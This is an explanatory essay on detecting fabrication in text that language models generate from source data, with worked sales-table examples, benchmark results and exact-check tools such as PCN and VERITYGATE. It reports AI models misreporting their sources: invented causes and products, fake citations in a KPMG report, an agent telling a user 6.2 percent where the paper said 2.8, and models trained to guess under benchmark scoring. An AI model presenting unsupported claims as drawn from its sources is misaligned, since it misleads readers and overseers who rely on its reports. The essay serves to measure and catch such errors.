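# Checking LLM-generated text against its source data to catch fabrication

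## What counts as fabrication when a text has a source

People often ask large language models to write from source material, for example to summarize a report, draft a letter from a patient's record, or comment on a table of figures. Most of the output is faithful to the source, but sometimes the model adds a cause or a quotation that appears nowhere in it. These additions read just like the sentences around them. Comparing the text with its source can catch them, but the checker must first decide what counts as fabrication.

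The generator is the model that writes the text. The source data is the material the text is supposed to rest on, such as documents, records or tables. It is fixed, meaning that nobody adds to it during writing or checking. In FACTS Grounding, a benchmark from Google DeepMind (2024), each of the 1,719 examples comes with a document and an instruction to rely on that document alone. The checker is the program, model or person that compares the text with the source data, one claim at a time. A claim is one statement that a reader can judge supported or unsupported on its own. It is supported if the source data states it, or if it follows from the source data by steps a careful reader would accept.

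A fabrication is a statement that generated text presents as coming from its source data when the data neither contains nor implies it. The term does not imply intent. An open guess is not a fabrication. For example, "The memo gives no reason for the fall; the move may have played a part" goes beyond the memo but does not mislead readers about where the idea came from.

The more common word, "hallucination", is looser. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations through Domain-Grounded Tiered Retrieval* (Haque, Mehdi and colleagues, 2026) applies it to the claim that Einstein won two Nobel Prizes in physics, a factual error that involves no source document. The paper also applies it to accurate but irrelevant facts about solar flares in an article on climate policy.

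### A worked example

Suppose the source data is a small sales table and a memo whose only content is that the West office moved in March.

| Region | Last year | This year |
|---|---|---|
| North | 100 | 120 |
| South | 80 | 80 |
| West | 60 | 50 |

The generator produces this text from the source: "Sales rose 4% to 250, led by the North. West fell after the office moved in March. Customers praised the new product."

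Those are three sentences but at least eight claims.

| Claim | Basis in the source data | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Sales this year came to 250 | 120 + 80 + 50 | Supported |
| Sales rose 4% | From 240 to 250, a rise of 4.17% | Supported |
| The North led the rise | North up 20, South level, West down 10 | Supported |
| Sales in the West fell | From 60 to 50 | Supported |
| The West office moved in March | The memo | Supported |
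| The fall came after the move | None | Unsupported |
| There is a new product | None | Unsupported |
| Customers praised it | None | Unsupported |

Neither 4% nor 250 appears anywhere in the table. Both are supported all the same, because anyone can add up the columns and divide.

The word "after" is harder to judge. The table has only one figure per year, so it can't show whether the West's sales dropped before or after the office moved in March. Most readers will also take "after" as a hint that the move caused the fall, and nothing in the memo supports that. "West fell, and the office moved in March" makes only supported claims, though putting the two facts together still suggests a link. How strictly a checker should treat such suggestions is a matter of judgement.

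The sentence is about customers' praise, but it also presupposes that the new product exists. A checker that tested only whether customers were pleased would miss that the product was invented too.

### Unsupported, false, contradicted, left out

The praise might be real, and the company may have a survey full of it that the generator never saw. The sentence would still be a fabrication, since the text presents it as drawn from the table and the memo. A claim is unsupported if the given source material doesn't back it up, whether or not the claim is true. Checks of this kind test for support because a checker can do so using only the text and its sources, but this means they will sometimes flag true statements.

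Often enough an unsupported claim is false as well. Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, describe a message, drafted by AI in their own work, that credited an attorney with an appellate decision. He had written about the decision but never litigated it. The sentence read naturally and went out unchecked. (Hobbs and Hinson founded a company that sells a checker, so the story suits them, but the type of error is a familiar one.)

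Researchers also separate claims that the source contradicts from claims that it doesn't address. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) lists both "unsupported information" and "contradictions". Haque and colleagues use the terms intrinsic hallucination, for output that distorts or contradicts the source, and extrinsic hallucination, for plausible content that nobody can verify. Under the definition used here, both are unsupported, and both are fabrications if the text presents them as coming from the source. They differ in how much work it takes to show that they are unsupported. A checker can show that "Sales in the West rose" contradicts the table by pointing to two cells. To show that "customers praised the new product" has no support, the checker has to go through all of the source data, which takes seconds here but could take days with a thousand pages.

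The generated text also leaves out that sales in the South stood still, but this is an omission, not a fabrication. Summaries have to omit things. Vectara, a company that sells hallucination detection and runs a public leaderboard of how faithfully models summarize, tells the models it tests to write no more than 20 percent of the original's length. But omitting a qualifier can make a claim too strong. If the table were headed "provisional figures", a flat "sales rose 4%" would claim more than the table supports, and a careful reader could fairly call it unsupported. Completeness also has to be measured separately, because a generator that wrote only "The West office moved in March" would fabricate nothing and still be useless as a commentary on sales.

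### Hard cases

A rule for rounding is harder to write than it seems. The exact rise is 4.1666…%, so "4%" and "4.2%" are both fine. "4.0%" is not, because a figure given to one decimal place should be correct to that place, and the correct digit is 2. Words are harder to judge than digits. The West lost a sixth of its sales, so "about a sixth" is plainly supported, but careful readers will disagree over "nearly a fifth" and still more over "sharply". The definition doesn't settle these cases, so whoever runs the check has to pick a tolerance and apply it consistently.

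Common knowledge can also cause trouble. "Sales averaged about 21 a month" requires the outside fact that a year has twelve months, and nobody would object to that. "The office moved at the end of the first quarter" describes a March move correctly only if the company's financial year starts in January. If the year starts in April, March is the end of the fourth quarter. A workable test is whether any careful reader would supply the missing step without looking anything up, and whether the step would hold for any company with this table. Vectara's instructions to models are stricter and forbid them to infer or to use internal knowledge, which, taken literally, would rule out the 4%.

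Whether a source supports a claim that something did not happen depends on how complete the source is. "No region except the West lost sales" is supported, provided the table lists every region. "No other office moved" is unsupported, because a memo about one office is not evidence about the others. The first claim in the example, that sales came to 250, also depends on completeness, since the total would be wrong if an East region were missing from the table. A careful reader will normally assume that a sales table is complete and that a memo is not, but the wording of a particular document can show otherwise.

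The source itself can be wrong. Suppose a clerk typed 80 for the South when the true figure was 90. "Sales rose to 250" is then supported but false, and comparing it with the table will not reveal the error. If a generator wrote 260 instead, by luck or from something in its training, its statement would be true but still a fabrication. The rule seems perverse, but it is needed because readers could not tell a generator's silent corrections from its inventions.

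A quotation needs more support from its source than a summary does, because quoting someone also means claiming that they said those words. Willison (2026) reproduced a correction in which The Times said a remark attributed to Pierre Poilievre, the Conservative leader in Canada, was an AI-generated summary of his views. The summary may have been fair, but a record of his views does not show that he made the remark.

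A reference also contains several claims: that the work exists, that it has this title, and that these people wrote it. *GPTZero's Chasing the Hallucinations*, an investigation by a company that makes AI-detection software, examined an October 2025 KPMG report on customer experience and AI agents. Five of the report's 45 citations pointed accurately to real sources. According to the breakdown quoted in Going Concern's *KPMG Redefines Excellence in the Age of AI*, another 28 had paraphrased titles or fake components attached to a real source, and the remaining 12 were too vague or flawed to determine. Most of the faulty citations therefore combined a real source with wrong details, and a single verdict on each would hide which part was wrong. According to Engadget's *A report on the benefits of AI*, the KPMG report also described AI systems that did not exist or could not do what KPMG said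 they did, and the Financial Times verified GPTZero's findings.

### How common it is

Two running counts give some sense of scale, and they measure very different things.

Hobbs and Hinson cite Vectara's table of 22 October 2026, where the latest releases from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic scored between 6.5 and 19.2 percent. Newer models were not reliably better: GPT-4.1, from April 2025, did better than all four at 5.6 percent, and Google's older Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 7.0 percent, compared with 12.1 percent for its Gemini 4 Argon.

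To get these figures, Vectara has each model summarize more than 7,700 articles, which range from news stories to technical manuals, some as long as 32,000 tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word). Vectara's own detection model then gives each summary a score between 0 and 1. The hallucination rate is the percentage of summaries that score below 0.5. Vectara leaves out articles that a model declines to summarize, but it also publishes the share of articles answered, because a model could improve its rate by refusing the difficult ones.

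The rate therefore counts documents, so a summary with five fabrications has the same effect as a summary with one. The share of faulty claims is probably much lower. If every summary contained ten claims and errors were independent, 12.1 percent of summaries would correspond to about 1.3 percent of claims. The detector's mistakes also affect the rate, since it can miss fabrications and flag accurate summaries. Vectara found higher rates on longer articles and on more complex ones, so the same model could do much better on short news items and worse on contracts.

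The other count comes from a database of court decisions about AI-fabricated material in legal filings, kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris. Hobbs and Hinson give its total as 2,292 cases in the update of 12 November 2026. By 23 November it had reached 2,334, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the cases involve people who represent themselves.

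Charlotin's database *AI Hallucination Cases* covers decisions in which a court or tribunal found, or at least implied, that a party relied on hallucinated material, plus a few in which AI use was alleged but never confirmed. It labels fabricated case law, false quotations and misrepresented case law separately. The entry for *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 New York case in which two lawyers filed a brief citing decisions that ChatGPT had made up, lists ten items of fabricated case law, seven of misrepresented case law and one false quotation. Misrepresenting a real decision also counts as fabrication here, because the decision is the source and does not support what the filing attributes to it.

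The number of cases in Charlotin's database fell over the first three quarters of 2026, from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 in the fourth quarter by late November. Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools. That explanation is compatible with the uneven results on Vectara's leaderboard, because a legal research tool that looks up cases is less likely to invent them, whereas a model summarizing a document adds to it even though it already has the text. Charlotin told Robert that there are not that many cases, all things considered. His database can't show whether he is right, because it omits false citations that no judge noticed, and nobody knows how many filings were written with a model's help.

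## Why an instruction not to invent is weaker than a check

The easiest way to deal with fabrication is to forbid it in the prompt, the text the model receives. Someone who wants a commentary on a sales table might add: "Use only the table and memo below, and do not add anything." Such an instruction often helps. The argument that a check is stronger has five premises: the instruction only makes fabrication less likely; the model can follow it only if it detects which claims lack support; other demands on the model conflict with it; it leaves no record of whether the model complied; and a checker can compare the finished text with the source and block text that fails. Some of these premises are better supported than others.

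### An instruction shifts probabilities

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, based on the prompt and on what it has written so far, and the program that runs the model picks one. Anh-Hoang, Tran and Nguyen (2025), in *Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models*, write the probability of a whole output y, given a prompt x, as a product of these steps:

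P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

The instruction is part of x, so adding it changes every factor on the right side of the formula. A good instruction makes "Customers praised the new product" much less probable, but like any other text in the prompt, it doesn't guarantee that unsupported statements have zero probability. Many programs discard the least probable tokens before picking one, but they discard by rank, and an unsupported word can rank high.

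A program that picks tokens at random according to their probabilities can fabricate even when the grounded output is more probable, because an ungrounded continuation with a 5 percent chance will still turn up about one time in twenty. Anh-Hoang and colleagues therefore describe hallucination too narrowly, as the case where the model gives an ungrounded output a higher probability than a grounded one. Setting the temperature, which controls how often the program picks less probable tokens, to zero removes the randomness, but the model then always writes its most probable token, which may be the unsupported one. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, tested 35 open-weight models, which anyone can download, at four temperatures and found that higher temperatures reduced fabrication for most of them.

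An instruction not to invent leaves some risk of fabrication, but that risk may be negligible, so the argument needs a number. The risk also depends heavily on the length of the text. Suppose an instruction reduces the risk to one in a thousand for each claim, and errors are independent. A summary with ten claims then has about a 1 percent chance of containing a fabrication, and a report with 200 claims has about an 18 percent chance. A checker that relies on a model's judgement doesn't rule out fabrication either. Only an exact check can rule out an error, and only if it is of the type the check covers.

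### The model has to notice what lacks support

An instruction not to add unsupported facts is useful only if the model can identify which facts are unsupported as it writes. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. They also asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", with the same condition. The prompt itself shows that there is one, but the model answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. Both tests date from the first half of 2025, and a newer model may pass them. They still show that a conditional instruction can fail because the model has to determine correctly whether the condition applies.

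Kalai and colleagues also prove a general link between writing and judging. Take a set of plausible statements, some valid and some erroneous. Turn a language model into a judge by counting a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above a fixed threshold, then test this judge on a mixture of half valid statements and half random errors. For a model that has gone through only the first stage of training, on a large body of text,

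error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in judging) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ, which is usually small at this stage, measures how poorly the model's probabilities match reality. Each person has one correct birthday and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is below 1 percent. If δ is close to zero, a model that misjudges 30 percent of birthday statements will get at least about 59 percent wrong when it writes them.

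This supports the premise, since a model will write errors wherever it can't distinguish valid statements from invalid ones. It gives less support to the idea that a checker would do better, because the errors in the theorem's test are random, whereas a real checker faces errors to which the generator assigned high probability. A judge built from the same model's probabilities would accept exactly those errors. The birthday case also concerns facts recalled from memory, whereas a generator with source data has the relevant facts in its input and has difficulty detecting when one is missing.

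*Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) introduces RIKER, a method that fills a database with invented facts and then uses templates to produce leases, sales reports and staff evaluations from it. Some questions ask about people who appear in none of the documents, or about missing details, such as the pet deposit in a lease with no pet clause. Any specific answer to these questions is a fabrication, so a program can score the answers without a model's judgement. With about 32,000 tokens of documents, GLM-4.5 and Qwen3-Next-80B were almost equally good at finding facts in a single document (93.6 and 91.4 percent). But GLM-4.5 never invented an answer about something missing, while Qwen3-Next-80B did so 40.9 percent of the time. These fabrication rates are imprecise because they rest on only about eleven questions, with eight runs each. Using many more questions,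 Roig also found that skill at finding facts and resistance to inventing them are separate abilities.

### Other demands pull the other way

Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues point out that under this scoring, the expected score for guessing is always at least as good as for admitting ignorance. Even a random guess at someone's birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average. Developers who tune their models to do well on such tests therefore end up with models that guess, and an instruction not to guess has to overcome that habit. The argument is convincing for exam questions, and extending it to reports is a reasonable extrapolation, because people who rate model output may well prefer a commentary that explains the fall in the West to one that leaves it unexplained. The argument also depends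 on how developers train models today, and it will weaken if benchmarks stop penalizing uncertainty, as Kalai and colleagues want.

The instruction is also only one of the rules in a prompt, and the more rules there are, the less likely a model is to follow them all. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) had five models write short essays while following between 10 and 160 rules at once, such as a word-count range, an exact closing sentence, and words to include or avoid. A program checked every rule. With 10 rules, between 59 and 94 percent of the essays obeyed all of them, depending on the model. With 40 rules, between 9 and 31 percent did. With 80, three models never obeyed them all, and the other two did so in 0.6 and 1.9 percent of essays.

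That collapse is weaker evidence against a ban on inventing than it may seem, because perfect compliance can vanish while the model still follows nearly every rule. A model that obeys each rule 95 percent of the time, independently, will obey all 80 in fewer than 2 percent of essays. Also, none of Eliav's rules concerned fabrication. His results do show that someone who puts the ban in a long list of other rules can't assume the model will follow the whole list. Moving 160 rules from the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation) to the user's message also changed compliance, raising it by 6.6 percentage points for one model and lowering it by 8.7 for another.

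Prompts can also contradict themselves. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to draft nurses' notes for the next shift. It went into service in three hospitals of Taipei Medical University in October 2024. Every prompt instructed the model to use only the data provided and to avoid new values, assumptions or inferences, but one also required "comprehensive nursing care recommendations", including priority interventions and preventive measures. It is hard to see how a model could recommend anything without inferring something. A nurse would know which inferences the hospital wanted, but the model had to work that out itself.

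### An instruction leaves no record

The instruction "do not add anything" doesn't show whether the model obeyed it. Asking the model whether it complied only produces another claim that needs checking.

The nursing project ran into this problem in early testing, when the model sometimes gave an average body temperature that did not appear in the patient's record. Such a figure would count as supported, like the 4% in the sales example, if the arithmetic was right and the note called it an average, but Chen and colleagues do not say whether the arithmetic was right. The team refined the prompts to forbid new values and inferences, and required a nurse to review, correct and confirm every note. They still considered the remaining risk unacceptable for vital signs, so they had the system display the recorded values directly instead of using the model for that part of the note.

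That was a clinical judgement. The team had no fabrication rate to base it on, before or after the prompts changed. They logged how often nurses edited a draft, which ranged from 51 to 86 percent depending on the hospital, shift and month. But they did not classify the edits, any of which might have removed an invented value, added something missing or just improved the wording. The logs keep both the draft and the final note, and Chen and colleagues plan to compare them.

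When a document only has to repeat a value, copying it with a program, as the hospitals did for vital signs, is better than either an instruction or a check because the value never passes through a model that could change it. Copying doesn't work for the parts of a document that need writing, and the hospitals kept the model for summaries of radiology and examination reports, where it seemed more reliable to them.

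### A checker has the finished text beside the source

A generator that has written "The West fell because" has to finish the sentence with some reason, even though the memo gives none. A checker reads the complete sentence and only has to decide whether the memo supports it. The difference is smaller for models that reason before answering, since they can draft a sentence, find it unsupported and drop it. In effect they check their own work, but the user still gets no independent verdict on the result.

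An LLM can misreport a source even when the source is in its prompt. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), which presents a checker for AI agents that carry out tasks on a computer, gives an example. One agent had to look up how well an image-captioning model performed. It opened the abstract of the relevant paper, which reports a 2.8 percent improvement in CIDEr, a score for captions, but told the user 6.2 percent. The checker caught the error by comparing the answer with what had been on the agent's screen. This is a single, selected example, so it can't show how often such errors happen.

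A check can also block text that fails it. *CuratorKIT* (2026) describes a toolkit for preparing training data in which a model compares each generated answer with the exact passage behind it, lists the supported and unsupported claims, and gives a score between 0 and 1. By default, the toolkit rejects answers that score below 0.7 and attaches the reason. An instruction neither records unsupported claims nor blocks the answers that contain them. But a check needs a rule that acts on its results to prevent more fabrication than an instruction does, because flags in a log that nobody reads don't stop anything.

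*Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tested whether removing the claims a checker flags improves answers that models wrote from retrieved passages. After removal, the share of answers labelled hallucinatory fell by 39, 26 or 4 percentage points, depending on which of three models judged them. The share fell with every judge, but the amounts vary so much that they are a poor guide to what a user would gain.

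### How much a warning achieves

Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, measured the effect of an instruction. They created 300 simulated patient cases, which physicians validated, and planted one false detail in each: a laboratory test, a physical or radiological sign, or a medical condition. HealthDay's *AI chatbots easily misled by fake medical info* lists some of the invented terms, including a blood test called "serum neurostatin" and a symptom called "cardiac spiral sign". The researchers ran every case through six models under three conditions (default settings, a warning in the prompt, and a temperature of zero), which produced 5,400 outputs. They counted a hallucination whenever a model elaborated on the false detail.

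Mount Sinai, the hospital system behind the study, describes the warning in its press release, *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, as a one-line caution that the information might be inaccurate. In their own summary, quoted by HealthDay, the researchers say the warning told models to use only clinically validated information and to acknowledge uncertainty instead of speculating. Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) later ran a similar test on GPT-5 in *New Model, Old Risks?*.

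| Model | Elaborated on the false detail, no warning | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of six models | 66% | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 23% |
| GPT-5 (follow-up) | 65% | 7.67% |

Setting the temperature to zero brought no significant improvement. The warning helped a lot, and it helped GPT-5 most. GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o without the warning, so the newer model improved only in how it responded to it. Even with the warning, GPT-5 elaborated on the false detail in about one case in 13. Reminders have also partly reduced a different problem. Nordqvist (2026), in *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study*, reports that they lowered the rate of potentially harmful choices from 16.6 to 10.1 percent across 20 models.

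Omar's results don't transfer directly to fabrication, because the false detail was in the patient case, which is the source data. The warning was therefore to doubt the source, whereas an instruction not to invent means sticking to it. A model that simply repeated "serum neurostatin was raised" from the case would be obeying that instruction, and a check against the case would pass the sentence too. The check could catch only elaboration, such as an explanation of what neurostatin does. This limit matters in practice because language models can repeat false medical claims from realistic hospital notes, according to a February 2026 study that Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* summarizes.

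### The evidence that models can refrain

The best evidence against the argument comes from Eliav's second experiment. He generated a fictional world of 8,780 solar systems, guilds and creatures, with names that could not have been in any model's training data, and gave models between 2,000 and 512,000 tokens of it. Some of his questions were about facts that were not in the text. The five models (Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two open-weight Qwen models) gave 5,760 answers to these questions, and none contained a fabrication.

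Indiscriminate refusals may partly explain the models' results on the longest texts. When a question contained a false premise, Claude Haiku declined to answer 90 percent of the time at 128,000 tokens, and Eliav acknowledges that his scoring can't distinguish a model that looked and found nothing from one that refuses by reflex. But up to 64,000 tokens, the same models answered 98 to 100 percent of the ordinary factual questions correctly, so they were finding facts in the text while declining to invent missing ones. An instruction not to invent is meant to produce this behavior, but Eliav does not report whether his prompts contained one. If they didn't, the result is even more impressive, but it isn't evidence about the effect of instructions.

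Roig's results are very different. His best model fabricated answers 1.19 percent of the time with 32,000 tokens of documents, and at 200,000 tokens every model he tested was above 10 percent. The difference is probably due in part to the models, because Roig's were all open-weight and mostly older. The questions may also contribute, because RIKER adds formatting instructions such as "Reply with only the number", which could push a model into giving one.

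Eliav's zero also rests on fewer questions than the total suggests. He wrote 120 questions about absent facts, 20 for each of six text lengths, and repeated them across models, formats and runs. A set that small could easily miss a weakness that shows up on one question in several hundred. GLM-4.5 had a rate of zero in the earlier RIKER study, but between 1.6 and 1.9 percent in Roig's larger one at the same document length.

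### Answering a question is not writing a report

In these experiments, each question draws attention to one possible gap. A model asked about the star of a fictional system has one fact to look for, and "the text does not say" is a complete and acceptable answer. When a model writes a sales commentary, no one asks it whether customers praised the new product. It raises the subject itself while completing a paragraph, and to avoid the fabrication it must leave out a sentence that no one requested. It has hundreds of chances to make that mistake in a single report.

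Planted details also make the task artificial because Omar and colleagues knew what each false detail was and where it was, so they could look for it in the output. In an ordinary report, an invention could be anywhere and may be a single word, like the "after" that links the fall in the West to the office move. An experiment that looks for one known detail will not count such inventions.

The task in Vectara's leaderboard is closer to report writing. Its prompt forbids inference and outside knowledge, yet the latest models still hallucinate at rates of 6.5 to 19.2 percent. Vectara has no comparison group without the instruction, so these rates don't show how much hallucination it prevented.

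A direct comparison would settle whether a check works better than an instruction. One generator would write reports from the same sources under four conditions: no precautions, an instruction not to invent, a check that removes flagged claims, and both. Reviewers who did not know which condition produced each report would then count the remaining fabrications and the supported claims that had gone missing. A brief search of research preprints found no 2025 or 2026 study that compares an instruction and a check on the same task. The claim that checks work better therefore rests on the premises above and on separate experiments that each tested only an instruction or only a check.

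### If newer models obey, why check?

GPT-5's response to the warning and Eliav's result of zero suggest that recent models follow such instructions much better than older ones, though Vectara's table shows that the trend isn't uniform. More importantly, the only way to find out whether a new model follows the instruction is to compare a sample of its output with the sources. A model's good record comes from checks that other people ran on other documents. That record may be enough for a low-stakes summary, but it is a weaker basis for trusting a patient's chart, where the reader needs to know whether this particular document is accurate.

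Checkers also make mistakes, and an instruction can prevent more fabrications than a mediocre checker removes. Suppose a report of 100 claims would contain two fabrications on average without precautions, and a checker catches 80 percent of fabrications. Suppose also that an instruction reduces fabrication by the same proportion as the warnings in Omar's experiments, which is a big assumption because the tasks are so different.

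| Fabrications left per report | No check | Check with an 80% catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 2.0 | 0.40 |
| Instruction, six-model average effect | 1.33 | 0.27 |
| Instruction, GPT-5 effect | 0.24 | 0.05 |

The check alone does far better than the instruction alone with the average effect, but worse with the GPT-5 effect, so "weaker" can't mean that an instruction always removes fewer fabrications. The last column is probably too optimistic, because the inventions that survive an instruction may be subtler than average and harder to catch. A checker built on the generator's own model may also share its blind spots, so *CuratorKIT* recommends a different and usually stronger model. A check also produces false alarms, so either the reader loses supported claims or someone has to spend time reviewing them.

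An instruction takes less work than a check. It adds one line to a prompt, while nurses in the Taiwanese hospitals spent an average of one to two minutes per patient reviewing, revising and confirming notes. Even with that review, the whole note took less time than writing it by hand had taken. The instruction is worth including because it takes so little work, but it doesn't replace a check. A broad ban can also make a model drop useful inferences, such as the 4% rise in sales, and each new rule in a crowded prompt makes it harder for the model to follow them all. Eliav suggests that beyond about 40 rules, developers should split them across several steps or add a validation pass, which is a form of check.

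### What the argument does establish

An instruction can reduce how often a generator fabricates, with some models by a lot. It can't show whether a particular document is free of fabrication, because the prompt is the same for the documents where it worked and the ones where it failed. A check produces a verdict on each claim in the document, which someone else can inspect and which can stop the document from going out. Testers have to measure the checker's catch rate separately to know how far to trust those verdicts. This argument doesn't assume that checks catch more fabrication than an instruction prevents, and it would still hold if a future model followed the instruction 99 times out of 100.

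It makes sense to use both an instruction and a check. A checker that catches 80 percent of fabrications misses a fifth of those that reach it, so fewer get through if an instruction reduces how many the model produces. The benefit is larger still under a zero-tolerance rule, which rejects a whole document for a single flagged claim. If each of a report's 100 claims has a 2 percent chance of being a fabrication, only about 13 percent of reports will contain no fabrications. If an instruction lowers that chance to 0.5 percent, about 61 percent will contain none, and far fewer reports will need a rewrite. Some systems combine the instruction and the check in one step, for example by having the generator test the web addresses it cites and correct the ones that fail.

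## Exact checks on numbers, names, quotations and references

Exact checks are the simplest because they require no judgement about meaning. A program uses fixed rules to look up a number, name or quotation in the source data and flags it if it isn't there. The check gives the same result every time and takes very little compute. But it covers only the parts of a text that fixed rules can compare, so a text can pass every exact check and still contain fabrications.

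### The procedure on the sales example

The procedure has five steps:

1. Extract every number, date, name, quotation and reference from the text.
2. Normalise units, spelling and rounding, so that "1.2 million" matches "1,200,000" and "St Louis" matches "Saint Louis".
3. Look up each item in the source data.
4. Recompute any figure that is missing from the source data but could follow from figures that are there.
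5. Flag whatever still has no match.

The sales commentary contains no quotations or references, but it does contain two numbers, a date and two names.

| Item in the text | What the program does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | Finds no such figure, then adds 120, 80 and 50 | Match |
| 4% | Finds no such figure, then divides 10 by 240 and rounds 4.17% | Match |
| March | Finds it in the memo | Match |
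| North, West | Finds both in the table | Match |

The program flags nothing. It confirms 250 and 4% by recomputing them, whereas a plain lookup would have flagged both by mistake. But three of the text's eight claims are fabrications, and the program has examined none of them. "Customers praised the new product" contains no number, date or proper name, so there is nothing to extract. The program misses the "after" that places the West's fall later than the office move for the same reason. It should also list the sentences it did not examine, so that readers don't take "no flags" to mean "no fabrications".

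To recompute a figure, the program needs to know which formula to use. If it compared every pair of figures in the table, it would find twelve different percentage changes, ranging from 17 to 140 percent. A false "sales rose 25%" would then pass, because the North sold 25 percent more than the South last year. It is safer to have the generator output its formula, or to allow only a few calculations, each tied to a particular label such as "total sales".

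### Rounding and labels

*Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) describes a stricter version of the lookup, developed at the World Bank. The source data is a set of records, each with an indicator, an entity, a time, a value and a unit, such as GDP growth, the Philippines, 2024, 5.7, percent. The model has to tag each number it writes with the identifier of one record. A program then compares the number with that record and displays a mark beside the number if they agree. A number without a tag gets no mark, even if it is correct.

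How closely a number must match its source depends on the application. A rule can require equality, allow rounding, accept equivalent scales such as "K" for thousands, or allow a set tolerance if the text includes a word like "about". Solatorio suggests requiring equality for drug doses and allowing a tolerance in journalism. Stricter rules leave more correct numbers unmarked.

Solatorio's formula rounds both the displayed number and the source value before comparing them. If the rule allows rounding to whole numbers, "4.4%" matches a true 4.17%, because both round to 4. A better rule rounds only the source value, to as many decimal places as the text shows, so "4.4%" fails.

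Checking that a number has the right label is harder than handling rounding. In "Sales in the South rose to 120", the name and the number are both in the table, but 120 is the North's figure. A program that looks up the name and the number separately will pass the sentence. Tags help because they show which record the model cited for the number. But the model could tag 120 with the North's record and still write "South", and the program would miss the error because it compares only the number.

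### A filter for bedside alerts

*Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* (Boulanger, 2026) describes a system that estimates the risk that a heart patient in intensive care will deteriorate. When the risk crosses a threshold, Claude writes a three-sentence alert. A filter extracts the numbers in the alert and looks for each one among the values in the prompt. If fewer than 90 percent have a match, the system discards the alert and fills in a fixed template. Boulanger writes that this check "bounds fabrication but not misinterpretation".

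A text with ten numbers could include one invented figure and still pass, so the bound on fabrication is looser than it sounds. But the alerts are so short that a single mismatch is usually enough to reject them.

Boulanger ran 180 alerts, generated from past patients' records, through the filter and a separate check on their form. The two checks rejected seven alerts, all by mistake. Four mentioned the "white blood cell count", and the form check flagged "white" as a demographic description, which it bars. The other three referred to the next 12 hours, the system's forecasting period, but 12 was missing from the list of permitted values. Earlier versions of the filter had also rejected the alert threshold and the digits in a case code.

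Every rejection of real output so far has been a false alarm. The filter may still be useful, because there may have been no invented numbers to catch. To measure its catch rate, someone would have to deliberately insert invented numbers into the text.

The filter doesn't compare words, so it can miss misinterpretations of the data. The software that prepared the prompts described every change in a laboratory value as "rising", even when the value was falling. An alert that repeated this error about troponin, a protein that signals heart damage, would pass. The fixed template, which uses no language model, made a similar mistake. In an example with made-up inputs, its text listed a blood-pressure reading as a main driver of a high risk score, although the reading had lowered the score. That text also passed because all its numbers were correct.

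### VERITYGATE

Gupta (2026), in *VERITYGATE*, tested a larger set of exact checks on explanations of credit card recommendations. An optimization program picks one to three cards to suit a person's spending, and a language model explains the choice. For each claim, the model also fills in a form that states the type of claim and lists the evidence records, entities and numbers behind it. The form then has to pass four gates:

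- **Evidence:** every record it cites exists.
- **Entities:** every card, spending category or currency is on an allowed list.
- **Numbers:** every number exactly matches an entry on an allowed list, apart from 0 to 3, which always pass.
- **Claim type:** the claim cites the right kind of record. A comparison of two cards, for example, must cite a record showing which card wins a spending category.

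Gupta used 50 spending profiles with three goals each, which makes 150 cases. Three models explained every case twice, once with the full evidence and the allowed lists, and once with only a short summary of the result. That gives 900 explanations per setting. The first setting had no repair. In the second, the models received a list of their errors and had one chance to fix them. These are the results with the full evidence:

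| Model | Claims rejected before repair | Claims surviving, before and after repair | Verified claims per explanation, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 80.3% | 19.7%, 28.0% | 1.60, 1.74 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 59.9% | 40.1%, 41.3% | 4.29, 3.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 47.9% | 52.1%, 54.3% | 7.15, 6.67 |

Repair clearly raised GPT-4o-mini's survival rate and slightly raised Sonnet's, while Llama's gain could be chance. But Llama's explanations had 0.71 fewer verified claims on average after repair, and Sonnet's had 0.47 fewer. GPT-4o-mini's had 0.14 more, which could be chance. A survival rate can rise because a model makes fewer claims, so it means little without the number of surviving claims. A second repair pass with Sonnet brought no clear improvement.

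Sonnet did not fabricate nearly half its claims, although the first column could be read that way. After repair, all 841 of its rejected claims had failed the claim-type gate, and only one had failed any other gate. At least 97 percent of the other two models' rejections also involved the claim-type gate. The original prompt did not tell the models which kind of record each type of claim needed, so a true statement about a card's fee would fail if it cited the wrong record. Three human raters reviewed 25 such rejections, and in 22 of them a majority agreed that the cited records were the wrong kind to support the claim. The citations in those cases are faulty, but other records may still support the statements.

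The number gate also raises false alarms. It rejected 2400.0 because the allowed list had 2400.00. It does no arithmetic, so it would also reject the 250 and the 4% in the sales example unless another program had already calculated them and added them to the list.

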